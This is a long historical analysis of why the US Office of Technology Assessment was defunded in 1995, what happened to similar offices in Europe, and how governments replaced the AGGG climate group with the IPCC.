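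Carter therefore judged the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation" or of national policy. He was much less definite about an imperfect defence, which might protect American missile silos or discourage a small attack, but might also provoke a Soviet build-up and end the treaty that limited such systems. He wrote that judging it would require a precise statement of its purpose, which the administration had not given.

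Much of the argument that followed was about which goal to judge the programme by. Carter's strongest conclusion applied to what Reagan had promised on television, but some officials were already defending the programme on more modest grounds. Carter quotes Robert Cooper, head of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, as saying that stopping even half the incoming missiles would leave the Soviets with no confidence in a first strike. Carter's paper does not refute that position. This distinction was easy to miss after Gibbons read long passages to the Senate committee and commentators started citing the paper as OTA's official verdict.

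The Defense Department complained of "numerous errors" and "false conclusions", and on 4 June Deputy Secretary William Taft asked OTA to withdraw the paper. The SDI office's study team, the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and three prominent scientists wrote technical critiques. One of the scientists, Frederick Seitz, had been the first witness at Daddario's hearings in 1963, when he was president of the National Academy of Sciences.

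Other critics accused Carter of revealing secrets. He had held a high security clearance, and the Livermore weapons laboratory had briefed him on its X-ray laser. An Army official who read the draft informally warned that it contained sensitive material controlled by other offices, but according to Warner neither Carter nor his OTA manager asked those offices to clear it. Carter's paper defends the decision to publish on the grounds that the physics was well known and the designs too vague for classified details to matter. A Livermore scientist disagreed, and told Senator Ted Stevens that some of the analyses had never appeared in the open literature. One senator asked the FBI to investigate, but the FBI wanted a request from the Board or an affected agency first. A Pentagon inquiry found nobody there "deliberately culpable".

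Gibbons sent the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three reviewers: Charles Townes, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the work behind the laser; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general; and William Perry, a former undersecretary of defence. All three praised the paper and told Gibbons not to withdraw it, and he did not.

That ruling deserves some weight, but less than the reviewers' reputations might suggest. Warner, the source for it, objects that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence and that Townes had opposed SDI publicly. The reviewers were also not entirely independent. Carter's introduction thanks Kent for his help, and the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1985) announces Perry as the next chair of its advisory council. But Warner had every reason to dispute the outcome, and he still reports that the three were unanimous. OTA's advisory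 council, however, told Gibbons that it was dissatisfied with the paper and that he should make sure OTA published nothing similarly flawed.

The Board had ordered a full assessment of missile defence a month before the paper came out. OTA published it in 1985, this time with an advisory panel that included Carter, as the Office of Technology Assessment recorded. It was more balanced and equivocal than the paper, though it still offered supporters little hope. Congress then ordered a classified study with an unclassified version in a spending law for fiscal 1986. The Office of Technology Assessment explained in the foreword that it could now examine a specific design, which it had lacked in 1985. The 1988 report concluded that a defence could at best destroy "a modest fraction" of Soviet missiles. It also found that the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" in its first real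 use, partly because nobody could foresee writing adequate software, as the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* reported.

The 1988 report, the slowest and most thorough of the three studies, had the clearest effect on policy, because Democrats used it to argue for scaling back the programme. The 1984 paper had more effect on OTA's reputation. The shortcuts taken on it do not fully explain the damage, since Republicans also resented the two later reports, which followed the full procedure. An advisory panel would have made the paper's finding harder to dismiss as one contractor's opinion, though still unwelcome. Before the paper appeared, Stevens had warned that Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of OTA by taking on such partisan subjects. Republicans were still resentful over missile defence when Congress defunded the office in 1995.

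### How useful was OTA?

In 1978 a House science subcommittee reported that OTA was essential and that committees found it useful and relied on it. But a year later Senator Jim Sasser, who chaired the subcommittee that set OTA's budget, passed on colleagues' complaints that most of its studies "end up in the warehouse gathering dust". Neither statement was based on a systematic count of what had happened to the studies. Even Warner, a critic of OTA writing after the missile dispute, judged its quality control to be as careful as that of Congress's audit and budget offices.

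Gibbons addressed this question in the report for fiscal 1984. He admitted that OTA had no measure of success as definitive as the market is for a company or peer recognition is for a scientist. Instead, he reported that OTA had served more than 64 committees and subcommittees, received more than 75 requests for testimony and briefings, drawn on about 1,200 outside experts, and received high-level visitors from 23 countries. These figures show that people wanted OTA's work, or at least accepted it, but not that it changed any decisions. They are also hard to compare over time, because The New Atlantis puts the number of outside experts at perhaps 2,000 a year, while OTA's own later account counts nearly 5,000 panellists and workshop participants.

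That same year, the advisory council looked into how Congress used OTA's work and found better evidence. In a 1983 law, Congress had made OTA responsible for appointing and overseeing a new commission on Medicare's payments to hospitals, which suggests that legislators trusted the office. The council also reported that OTA's popularity made it hard for the staff to plan ahead, because they had to do studies required by law.

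OTA later examined its own policy analysis. By its account, five staff members reviewed a sample of 18 reports and asked current and former congressional staff of both parties for their views. The method was reasonable, and asking users was better than counting briefings. But the reviewers were judging their colleagues' work, and most of the 14-member panel advising them were senior OTA staff.

OTA's influence is harder to measure than an audit office's because OTA stayed neutral and made no recommendations. An audit office can count how many of its recommendations the government adopts. A committee could choose one of OTA's options without saying where the idea came from, and a committee that rejected all of them might still have understood the issue better. Case histories like the polygraph study are therefore the best evidence available, but they depend heavily on the judgment of whoever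 tells them.

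## Why did Congress close OTA, and what happened to the offices modelled on it?

In November 1994 Republicans won both chambers of Congress, taking the House for the first time in 40 years. Their platform, the Contract with America, promised that a Republican House would cut committee staffs by a third and cut the congressional budget on its first day, as Representative Wayne Allard reminded colleagues in the Congressional Record (1995). OTA was the only one of the four agencies doing research for Congress that the new majority abolished. It closed on 29 September 1995, three months after the House voted to save a smaller version of it.

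### The votes of 1995

Senate Republicans moved against OTA first. Kunkle, writing before the outcome was decided, reported that their policy committee wanted to abolish the office and thought the Congressional Research Service could take over many of its duties. The new House leaders never formally filled the six House seats on OTA's board, so, according to the Congressional Research Service, the board's senators acted alone in its last months. Three House members still spoke up for OTA in June, including Amo Houghton, a New York Republican and former head of the Corning glass company. A Democratic colleague praised him as the best chairman the board had had.

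Congress's own budget for fiscal 1996 reached the House floor on 21 June. The bill, written by a subcommittee chaired by Ron Packard, a California Republican, gave OTA nothing. Vic Fazio, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, proposed $18.6 million, about 15 per cent less than OTA had been getting. Houghton then offered a substitute that would have ended OTA as a separate agency and moved its core staff into the Congressional Research Service with $15 million. This would have cut OTA's funding by about a third and its jobs from 190 to 140.

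To keep the bill's total unchanged, Houghton took the money from the Library of Congress, the only agency due for an increase. Packard could then present the vote as a choice between OTA and the Library. He warned that the Library would lose 306 employees and a quarter of its cataloguing. Fazio replied that the subcommittee still had $26 million of its allowance unspent, so negotiators could restore the Library's money later.

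The Research Service's history contradicts itself on what happened next. It states that the amendment did not pass, but it also quotes a Senate committee report saying that the House adopted it. The roll calls settle the matter:

1. On 21 June the House agreed by 228 to 201 to replace Fazio's version with Houghton's, as the Congressional Record shows.
2. It then rejected the amended version by 213 to 214. Democrats protested that the chair had closed the vote while two of their members were standing at the front with their voting cards out.
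3. The next day the majority leader, Dick Armey, defended the ruling, but conceded that many Republicans felt "their victory had been snatched from them". He asked the House to cancel the second vote and hold it again. This time the amendment passed by 220 to 204, according to the Congressional Record.

The House voted to keep OTA's work going, with about 30 Republicans joining nearly all the Democrats. The Research Service's statement that the amendment failed is true only of the cancelled vote.

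The Senate Appropriations Committee wanted to end OTA and objected to the House's plan to save it by merging it with the Congressional Research Service. It argued that the two agencies differed so much in purpose, method and management that a merger would "substantially harm" the Research Service. Senator Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, proposed $15 million for OTA and a plan to combine it with Congress's audit office and the Government Printing Office inside the Library of Congress by 2002. The Senate set his amendment aside on 20 July by 54 to 45, as the Consortium of Social Science Associations reported in *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995).

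A conference committee from both chambers then had to write a single text. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) had quoted Packard, in *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), as promising to "fight to shut it down in conference". He succeeded when the negotiators took the $15 million back out of the Research Service, restored the Library's money, and set aside about $3.6 million in new funds to close OTA. Members could then only accept or reject the whole $2.18 billion bill.

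President Clinton vetoed that bill in October because he did not want Congress to fund itself while the rest of the government's budget was unsettled. The veto was not about OTA, which had already closed. The replacement bill, the *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995), became law in November without reviving the office.

### Did Congress close OTA to save money?

The leadership could comfortably have met its promise to voters without closing OTA. Packard called the office "a place to start" with shrinking government, but it cost about $22 million a year, only about 1 per cent of the bill that funded Congress. That bill was roughly a tenth of 1 per cent of the federal budget. The conference report, as Packard presented it in the Congressional Record, cut Congress's spending by $205.7 million and eliminated 2,614 jobs. The audit office alone lost $75 million.

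Houghton's amendment would have saved $7 million and kept OTA's work going. If the leaders had mainly wanted savings, they could have accepted it and perhaps asked for more. They rejected it twice on the floor and again in conference. On the second day, Packard told the House that the Speaker, Newt Gingrich, "very strongly" opposed it. The symbolic value of abolishing a whole agency probably mattered more to them than the $22 million. Some Democrats also saw symbolic value in closing OTA. Tim Roemer of Indiana, who had never voted for one of these bills, supported the final version and listed the cut to OTA among its "tough choices".

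OTA's defenders argued that it paid for itself, but their figures vary in quality. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record, Fazio said the Social Security computer study had saved $368 million, which is plausible. He also said OTA had saved $60 billion by warning about the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal scheme to make fuel from coal and shale. Congress shut the corporation down in the mid-1980s, when falling oil prices had already ruined the case for it, so OTA can claim only a small part of that sum.

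### Was OTA duplicating other agencies?

Packard's main public argument was that the Research Service had a science division, the audit office had scientists, and either "can do the same thing as OTA". Some members had raised this objection in the debate over creating OTA, and Senator Jim Sasser told OTA in 1979 that colleagues kept raising it. Packard called OTA's staff "good, solid professionals".

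Defenders replied that the other agencies did different work. Senator Daniel Inouye, a Hawaii Democrat, said that the audit office employed auditors and accountants, not scientists, and that the Research Service was busy answering members' requests. Representative David Skaggs of Colorado pointed out that neither had room to take on more. The same bill froze the Research Service's budget and cut the audit office's by 15 per cent, with further cuts to follow, so the agencies that Packard wanted to take over OTA's functions would get no extra money for the work.

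The Senate committee's objection that OTA and the Research Service were too different to merge weakens the claim that they duplicated each other's work. It counts against that claim more than anything the Democrats said, because it came from members who also wanted OTA closed.

The large gap left by OTA's closure also suggests that other agencies had not been doing its work. OTA in its mature years published 20 to 30 reports a year. The audit office published its first technology assessment in 2002, seven years after the closure, and had produced only 16 by April 2020. Congress briefly used the National Academies more often, then returned to its earlier level of use.

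A critic could take the same figures to mean that OTA's work duplicated nothing but that legislators had little interest in it. Congress could order and pay for as many assessments as it liked, and for years it ordered almost none. The steady flow of work before 1995 does not refute this, because OTA's staff had always helped to drum up requests.

### Was OTA too slow?

The most common complaint about OTA, from supporters as well as critics, was probably that it was slow. Congress often had to decide before a full study was finished. Packard complained that reports arrived too late to be useful. He also said that OTA had refused to study the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas that Congress had cancelled after spending billions. Robert Walker, a Republican who chaired the House science committee in 1995, later wrote that delayed reports might have had some intellectual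 value but "did not help Congress, which funded the agency, do its job".

The members who defended OTA described a faster service. In September 1994, Michael Oxley, an Ohio Republican, asked OTA to estimate what telephone companies would have to spend to make new equipment open to lawful wiretaps. By June 1995 he had the preliminary results and expected the final report a month later. A long report could also be useful for a later vote, even if it came too late for the one that prompted it. After the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, the leaders of a defence subcommittee drew on work OTA had already done on terrorism.

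The complaint that OTA was slow was fair, but it explains little about why Congress closed the office in 1995. The alternatives were not obviously quicker. Packard suggested the National Academies, universities and private contractors, but Jon Peha, the Carnegie Mellon professor who defended OTA's refusal to make recommendations, has noted that university research rarely appears when Congress most needs it. Congress could also have tried to make OTA faster by changing its procedures. Fazio invited the new majority to do this, but nobody on the other side proposed a change.

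### Was OTA biased?

Many Republicans believed that OTA leaned towards the Democrats. The suspicion began with the 1977 quarrel over Senator Kennedy's influence and grew with the missile defence reports of the 1980s. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, said the office was "obsessed" with proving that Reagan's missile shield was wrongheaded. The suspicion probably deepened in 1993, when Gibbons, OTA's director for 14 years, left to become President Clinton's science adviser. In 2004 The New Atlantis judged the belief that OTA was biased to be the most important reason Republicans opposed bringing it back.

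Yet in the floor debates Packard did not accuse OTA of bias, and some of its old Republican adversaries tried to save it. Ted Stevens, who had warned Gibbons in the 1980s that partisan subjects could destroy the office, co-sponsored the Hollings amendment. So did Orrin Hatch of Utah, who had fallen out with Gibbons's predecessor in the late 1970s over a proposed study of population growth that discussed contraception. According to Fazio, committees had made bipartisan requests for 85 per cent of OTA's 21 major reports in 1994.

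Packard did not need to make the charge in public, since duplication was a more polite reason and would lose him fewer votes. Resentment may have influenced the leaders who made the decision, but it does not seem to have been widespread even among the Republicans who knew OTA best. The structure of Congress also contributed to the suspicion. Democrats controlled the House from OTA's founding until 1995, so every House committee chair who requested a study before then was a Democrat. Peha notes that a minority party will naturally suspect bias in such conditions, whatever the reports contain.

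Some supporters of technology assessment criticised OTA for a different reason. Richard Sclove, writing for the Woodrow Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, argued that OTA presented policy analysis as more objective than it can be, because someone has to decide which effects and values count. He wanted ordinary citizens to participate more. His argument had no visible influence on the closure, but it was close to the thinking of some of the European offices.

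### Who would fight for it?

Fazio's list of OTA's supporters included the chief of Lockheed Martin, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Sally Ride, the first American woman in space. OTA also had 220 votes in the House and 45 in the Senate, but too few people in the right positions would risk something for it. In *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995), AIP counted the members likely to write the bill's final text and found that almost every Republican among them opposed OTA. AIP also correctly predicted that members would not defeat the whole bill over one small agency, and that Clinton would not fight Congress about how it ran its own affairs.

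OTA's rules made it useful to committee chairs but left it almost unknown to other members, who could call the Congressional Research Service with a question but could not order an OTA study. In January 1995, the Democratic chairs who had used OTA most lost their posts, and many new Republicans who had never used it joined Congress.

OTA's lack of powerful defenders and the leaders' wish to abolish a whole agency explain the closure better than cost, duplication or slowness. Bias probably made OTA an easier choice. The closure was also less inevitable than it looks now. If five senators had switched their votes, both chambers would have voted to keep the work going, and Packard would have had far less room to end it.

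Congress created OTA in large part because it wanted a counterweight to the president. A Republican Congress facing a Democratic president had as much reason as any to want its own experts, but it closed OTA and shrank the audit office. Representative Jim Moran of Virginia predicted that members would depend more on industry lobbyists.

### Why OTA has not come back

Because the 1972 Act is still law, Congress could reopen OTA by funding it and appointing a board. Rush Holt, a physicist and New Jersey Democrat, tried for about ten years to persuade it to do so. The Scientist's *Informing Congress* reported that he introduced a bill to restore the office. He also offered an amendment to replace some of its lost capabilities, which the House defeated 115 to 252, according to SpaceRef. Another attempt failed on the House floor in June 2018. All seven sponsors named in Nextgov's *Congress Says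 It Doesn’t Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018) were Democrats, whereas a Republican had led the effort to save OTA in 1995.

The closest attempt to revive OTA came in 2019, when the House, which Democrats had retaken, voted $6 million for it. The final act instead added $40 million to the budget of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), as the audit office is now called. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020) attributes the defeat largely to a study Congress had ordered from the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises on how government works. The study recommended strengthening GAO and the Research Service, and setting up a small office of science advisers to help members use the information they already received.

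The Academy never compared a revived OTA with these options. Michael McCord, a panel member, explained that Congress had not reinstated the office in 25 years, which raised doubts about whether it would sustain one. The worry was reasonable, but it made the panel's argument circular, because Congress had asked for independent advice on what it needed and the panel treated Congress's past inaction as part of the answer. At a hearing that December, Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat, said that closing OTA "didn't save the government a dime" but "probably made us dumber", and objected that the panel should not have been judging the politics.

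Old grievances against OTA resurfaced at the same hearing, and neither side seems to have argued about what a new office would do. According to *OTA Revival Hits A Wall* (2019), published by Casten's office, the committee's senior Republican, Frank Lucas, recalled that colleagues had seen OTA as duplicative and no longer unbiased. Another Republican cited the Heritage Foundation's 1984 complaint about the missile defence paper. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, replied that reading OTA's work on missile defence could have saved taxpayers $25 billion.

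Congress also has fewer people to read such reports. The Academy found that committee staff fell by 38 per cent between 1981 and 2015, and hearings fell by 63 per cent between the 1979–80 and 2015–16 Congresses. A revived OTA would send its studies to committees with less time to use them than earlier committees had.

### Technology assessment inside the audit office

GAO slowly became OTA's substitute, without any change in the law. In 2001 Congress told it to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment, and GAO studied the use of fingerprints, face recognition and similar methods at the border. It consulted 35 outside experts through the National Academies and published the result in November 2002. Senate appropriators then restricted the work to subjects of national importance that had the support of the leaders of both chambers, a much stricter condition than OTA had faced. GAO did not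 receive regular funding for the work until fiscal 2008, when it got $2.5 million.

In 2019, at Congress's direction, GAO created a team for science, technology assessment and analytics. It started with 49 staff, and GAO planned to expand it to as many as 140. The team has since grown to more than 100 and has published assessments on subjects including AI in health care and the environmental and human effects of generative AI. Its staff also audit federal science programmes and write guides on costs and schedules, so the headcount overstates how much of OTA's capacity Congress has recovered.

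Critics doubt that an audit office is suited to technology assessment. McCord said that GAO is designed to review what agencies have done, not to anticipate what a technology may do. Peter Blair, a former assistant director of OTA, thought GAO had been slow to build its assessment capability. GAO's advantages are its existing access to agencies, its reputation for checking facts, and a budget that a small political shift is unlikely to eliminate.

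That last advantage has limits. In June 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget roughly in half, while GAO was finding that the Trump administration had unlawfully withheld money Congress had approved. The proposal was unrelated to technology assessment, but it would presumably have affected GAO's science team too. Congress kept GAO's funding flat in the final act for fiscal 2026, and OTA remained unfunded.

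### The European offices

Legislatures in Europe set up offices for the same purpose as OTA but with different owners, budgets and electoral calendars, so comparing them with OTA helps show whether its history was typical. Two of the six offices below have lost their public funding.

| Office | Started | Owner or main funder | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish Board of Technology | Mid-1980s | Danish state, under an act of parliament | Lost its grant after 2011; became a private foundation |
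| Rathenau Institute, Netherlands | 1986 | Dutch education ministry, through the national academy of sciences | Still at work |
| European Parliament's panel on science and technology | 1987 | European Parliament | Still at work |
| Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, Britain | 1989 | Both houses of Parliament | Still at work |
| Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag | 1990 | German parliament, through a contract with a research centre in Karlsruhe | Still at work |
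| Flemish institute for society and technology, Belgium | 2000 | Flemish Parliament | Closed at the end of 2012 |

Ownership does not distinguish the offices that survived from those that did not. Parliaments owned the British, European and Flemish offices, and closed only the Flemish one. Governments paid for the Dutch and Danish bodies, and only the Danish one lost its funding. The Bundestag has renewed its contract for the German office since 1990, under several different coalitions. That arrangement looks the easiest to end, because the Bundestag could let the contract expire.

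Budget size doesn't explain survival any better. OTA was much larger than any of these offices, but a small budget did not protect the Danish and Flemish bodies. Each cost no more than a few million euros a year, and the better-funded Dutch institute has outlived them both. Closing a small office saves little money, but it is also easy to do.

A change of government may explain the Danish closure but not the Flemish one. Denmark changed government in September 2011, and the 2012 finance act ended the board's grant. The Flemish Parliament closed its institute midway between the elections of 2009 and 2014. The British office survived the changes of government in 1997 and 2010, and the German office survived those of 1998, 2005 and 2021. A new majority can be dangerous for an assessment office, as it was for OTA, but most changes of majority have done no harm.

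A more promising explanation is the number of legislators an office serves directly. The British office began on donations because Parliament would not pay for it at first, and it became permanent in 2001. It is best known for briefings of about four pages that any member can read before a debate. In Germany the party groups choose topics together, so the opposition has a stake in the work. The Danish board was famous abroad for its consensus conferences, in which a panel of ordinary citizens questioned experts and wrote a joint verdict. The conferences were aimed at the public at least as much as at the members who voted on the budget.

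The Dutch institute weakens this explanation, because it too has a duty to encourage public debate and has survived for four decades. Six offices is also a small sample, and both closures came when European governments were seeking savings after the financial crisis. Still, the British and German practices would have addressed one of OTA's real weaknesses, its narrow circle of users.

Denmark's case also shows that an office can survive the loss of guaranteed public funding. The board became a non-profit foundation in 2012 and has since relied on contracts and research projects, many of them financed by the European Union. It still organises citizens' consultations, but the Danish parliament no longer guarantees its income.

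## Why did governments replace an expert climate group with an intergovernmental panel?

Three international organisations set up the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases (AGGG) in 1986. Unlike OTA, which answered to a board of legislators and which Congress could close, the AGGG answered to no government. Its members were free to say what they thought about climate change, but no government had asked them to, and within a year governments had agreed to create their own panel. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) gives the most detailed account of how this happened. Agrawala had worked for the IPCC in the mid-1990s and corresponded or spoke with several of the people involved.

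### The Villach meeting

Eighty-nine scientists from 29 countries and the sponsoring organisations met in Villach, Austria, in October 1985 to discuss the greenhouse effect. The sponsors were the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), a non-governmental body. Many of the scientists worked for governments, but all came in a personal capacity, and the organisers asked them to leave national policy aside.

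Participants at the Villach conference agreed that in the first half of the 21st century the world could see a rise in temperature "greater than any in man's history". Agrawala quotes the statement with "would" instead of "could", while *Villach Konferenz*, a page by Germany's environment agency, has "could". The weaker word seems more likely to fit, since the participants declined to attribute the warming already observed to greenhouse gases alone.

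The science behind the statement was mostly not new. *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change* (Franz, 1997) compared it with earlier assessments and found nearly the same numbers. In 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences report had estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 °C, and Villach gave the same range. Participants were most struck by the finding that methane, nitrous oxide and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) together mattered almost as much as carbon dioxide, so the equivalent of doubled carbon dioxide could arrive by about 2030. American scientists had made the point about other gases two years earlier, but many of the engineers and biologists at Villach were hearing it for the first time.

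The advice was new, however. Thomas Malone, an American scientist who had told Congress in 1984 that the evidence called for "caution not panic", announced at Villach that he had changed his mind and wanted governments to start work on a treaty. Franz thinks the scientists went further than their predecessors partly because they had no national agency to please and partly because governments had adopted a treaty on the ozone layer seven months before. This is persuasive, and it explains much of the trouble that followed, since a government could accept the scientists' account of the atmosphere and still ask who had authorised them to recommend a treaty.

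### A group with "no money and no muscle"

The Villach scientists asked the three sponsors for a small task force that could, if necessary, get governments to consider a climate convention. The resulting group, the AGGG, first met in Geneva on 1 and 2 July 1986. Agrawala counts six members, two for each sponsor, but Potter (1986), in *Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases Established Jointly by WMO, UNEP, and ICSU*, lists seven, adding the American geographer Gilbert White. Potter's list is probably more reliable because he ran the WMO department concerned and was writing at the time. Only one of the seven, Mohamed Kassas of Egypt, came from a developing country.

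The group was supposed to review studies of greenhouse gases every two years and to assess from time to time how fast the gases were accumulating and with what effects, but it had no budget for either task. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist who sat on the group and later became the IPCC's first chairman, recalled that it had "no money and no muscle". It had no formal duty to report to the governing bodies of its three sponsors or to national governments. One observer told Agrawala that its members resembled private consultants to the heads of the three organisations.

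### The limits proposed in 1987

Gordon Goodman, an AGGG member who ran the Beijer Institute in Stockholm, found money outside the UN for the group's best-known activity, two workshops in the autumn of 1987, one at Villach and the other at Bellagio in Italy. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund, an American foundation, paid for them. Goodman planned the workshops with George Woodwell, an American ecologist, and Michael Oppenheimer, then a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group. In his 2007 blog post *How the IPCC Got Started*, Oppenheimer writes that the AGGG's main accomplishment was perhaps to give official cover to these more activist experts. Many of the AGGG's own members were too busy to have much say.

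The workshops proposed that policymakers limit warming to 0.1 °C per decade and sea level rise to 20 to 50 millimetres per decade. The temperature limit came mainly from ecology, in particular from how fast some tree species can migrate as the climate shifts. For sea level, a Dutch coastal engineer helped the participants consider how well countries could cope. They then estimated that keeping to 0.1 °C per decade could require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by up to two thirds, on top of large cuts in other gases.

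Such limits are appealing because they turn a general worry into a standard for judging a government's policies. The participants knew the science was uncertain, but argued that most responses would come too late if governments waited until the uncertainty was acceptably small.

Agrawala has three objections to the figures. They came from workshop participants, not from the AGGG, which had the mandate. The science was also too limited to support them, because a threshold that holds for one forest or coastline does not hold for every natural and human system. He thought the science was still too limited ten years later. Finally, he argues that deciding how much climate change is tolerable is a value judgement, which scientists "were not qualified to make".

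The last objection is the most serious, since people who could lose their coastline and people who could lose their coal industry might agree on all the science and still choose different limits. But it is a bit unfair to the workshops, which proposed numbers and left the decision to policymakers. Some officials from national environment agencies and cabinet offices also took part at Bellagio, though they had no power to commit their governments. Governments eventually adopted a temperature limit in the Paris Agreement of 2015, so the idea of a limit was sound enough, but the scientists of 1987 lacked the standing to get governments to adopt one.

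### The compromise in Washington

UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, had just helped to bring about the ozone treaty and wanted to do the same for climate. After Villach he wrote to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, urging the United States to act. An interagency board debated the reply in 1986. The main account of that debate is by two American officials, Hecht and Tirpak (1995), in *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, and the agencies they describe wanted quite different things:

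- The Department of Energy rejected the Villach report because government officials had not written it. Agrawala suspects rivalry as well. The department was preparing its own climate assessment, competed with the Villach organisers for the same scientists, and had tried to promote its work at Villach with little success.
- Senior officials in the Reagan administration thought that the evidence was inconsistent and incomplete, and that acting on it would probably be expensive.
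- The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department supported a treaty. They thought that an assessment led by governments could first settle the disputed science, much as assessments of the ozone layer had done.

The agencies agreed to propose an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess climate change. They could support the plan without agreeing about climate change because each expected something different from it. The Energy Department got official experts, and officials who wanted to "buy time" got a reason to postpone decisions. Supporters of a treaty got other governments involved, which made a treaty more likely. The officials who wanted delay misjudged the plan, because the panel's first report, in 1990, helped start the treaty negotiations.

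The United States also wanted more control than it had over the AGGG or UNEP. Tolba had alienated some US allies in Latin America during the ozone talks, and American officials did not want him to run climate policy in the same way. So they proposed that WMO and UNEP sponsor the panel jointly. ICSU dropped out, partly because it was not an intergovernmental body. The International Science Council, ICSU's successor, says the scientists involved in the Villach meetings also wanted to keep research independent of governments.

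Oppenheimer reports a letter from William Nitze, a State Department official, saying that Washington supported the IPCC partly to stop activists like Oppenheimer from controlling the agenda. This is plausible, but the two workshops took place months after WMO and UNEP had adopted the American idea, so alarm about them could have strengthened American support in 1988 but could not have prompted the proposal. There is also less independent evidence of what happened in Washington than the number of accounts suggests. Agrawala relies heavily on Hecht and Tirpak for the debate between the agencies, and later histories rely on both accounts. Agrawala also admits that much of the later design work in Washington is "still shrouded in mystery".

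Other governments agreed partly because of American influence, but also because climate policy would affect energy and farming nearly everywhere and they wanted a say in the assessment. *Origin and Design* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on the IPCC, quotes a further argument from Bolin. When the American climatologist Stephen Schneider doubted that the world needed another assessment, Bolin replied that many developing countries "simply don't trust assessments" in which their own scientists and policymakers have had no part. The AGGG had only one member from a developing country, so it could hardly have met that objection.

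### Did the summer of 1988 create the IPCC?

A common account attributes the creation of the IPCC to the events of 1988. That summer the United States had a severe heat wave and drought, and James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, told a Senate committee he was 99 per cent certain that the warmth of the 1980s was not a chance fluctuation. At the end of June a conference in Toronto with 341 delegates called for a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. The IPCC first met that November, so it looks like a response to these events. Oppenheimer wrote in 1989 that the Toronto meeting had provided impetus for the panel, and the International Science Council's history places the start of planning after Toronto and the hot summer. The IPCC's *Timeline* starts in 1988, so it doesn't show whether planning began earlier.

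The order of events rules this account out:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1985 | Villach meeting |
| 1986 | US agencies settle on an intergovernmental assessment; the AGGG first meets in July |
| May 1987 | WMO's congress asks for "appropriate mechanisms" to study greenhouse gases |
| Early June 1987 | WMO's Executive Council requests an intergovernmental mechanism |
| 17 June 1987 | UNEP's Governing Council backs the request |
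| September to November 1987 | The Villach and Bellagio workshops propose limits |
| 25 March 1988 | WMO asks governments whether they want to join an "Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change" |
| June 1988 | Heat wave, Hansen's testimony and the Toronto conference |
| November 1988 | First session of the IPCC |

The clearest evidence is UNEP's decision *Global climate change* (1987). In it, the council urged Tolba to respond positively to the plan for an intergovernmental mechanism and welcomed his plans to support the Toronto conference, which was a year away.

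The June 1987 decision left much undecided, including the panel's name, membership and scope. Officials in Washington and at WMO worked these out over the following months. One of them, the Swedish meteorologist Bo Döös, borrowed from an intergovernmental panel that had overseen a global weather experiment in the 1970s. The US representative at WMO resisted the resulting proposal, so the United States never formally submitted it. WMO's Secretary-General instead sent governments a slightly modified version.

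Agrawala allows that the publicity of 1988 could still have affected how seriously governments took the panel. The panel's task grew beyond the assessments of the size, timing and impact of climate change that the 1987 resolutions had requested. WMO's *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (1988), the founding resolution, added "realistic response strategies". That December, the UN General Assembly asked for a review that would also cover elements of a possible climate convention (IPCC 2007). Agrawala traces the wider scope mainly to N. Sundararaman, a WMO official who had worked on a similarly broad American assessment in the 1970s, and to Malta, which proposed the General Assembly's request.

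The founding resolution also corrected the AGGG's two main faults. It made the choice of representatives the "sole prerogative of sovereign governments", advised them to send people of the highest possible rank, and required the panel to report to the governing bodies of WMO and UNEP. The AGGG held its last meeting in 1990, and the IPCC's first report overshadowed the four volumes from the AGGG's workshops.

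### Could governments have done without the IPCC?

Agrawala considers three alternatives: a treaty straight after Villach, a stronger AGGG, and an intergovernmental panel set up earlier.

The case for an immediate climate treaty is that governments had already signed other environmental treaties on evidence that was no stronger. By one account, the evidence on climate in 1985 was at least as strong as the evidence on ozone when governments adopted the ozone convention that year, and probably much stronger than the evidence on acid rain when they signed a treaty in 1979. But in both cases a group of influential governments already wanted a treaty, and no such group existed for climate. Cutting carbon dioxide emissions would also have meant restructuring the energy supply of most economies.

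Agrawala's conclusion that a climate treaty was out of reach in 1985 looks right. Most of the American agencies opposed even opening negotiations, and as late as 1992 the United States accepted a climate treaty only without binding targets. Even a framework treaty that committed nobody to much, like the ozone convention of 1985, would probably have met resistance, because governments could see that binding limits might follow, as they soon did for ozone.

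His case against the AGGG is weaker, because the sponsors could have fixed most of the faults he lists by giving the group a budget, more members from developing countries and a duty to report to governments. He also says the group had no specific mandate on the issues it was to address, which is hard to reconcile with the two tasks Potter describes. A well-funded expert panel might have produced equally good science.

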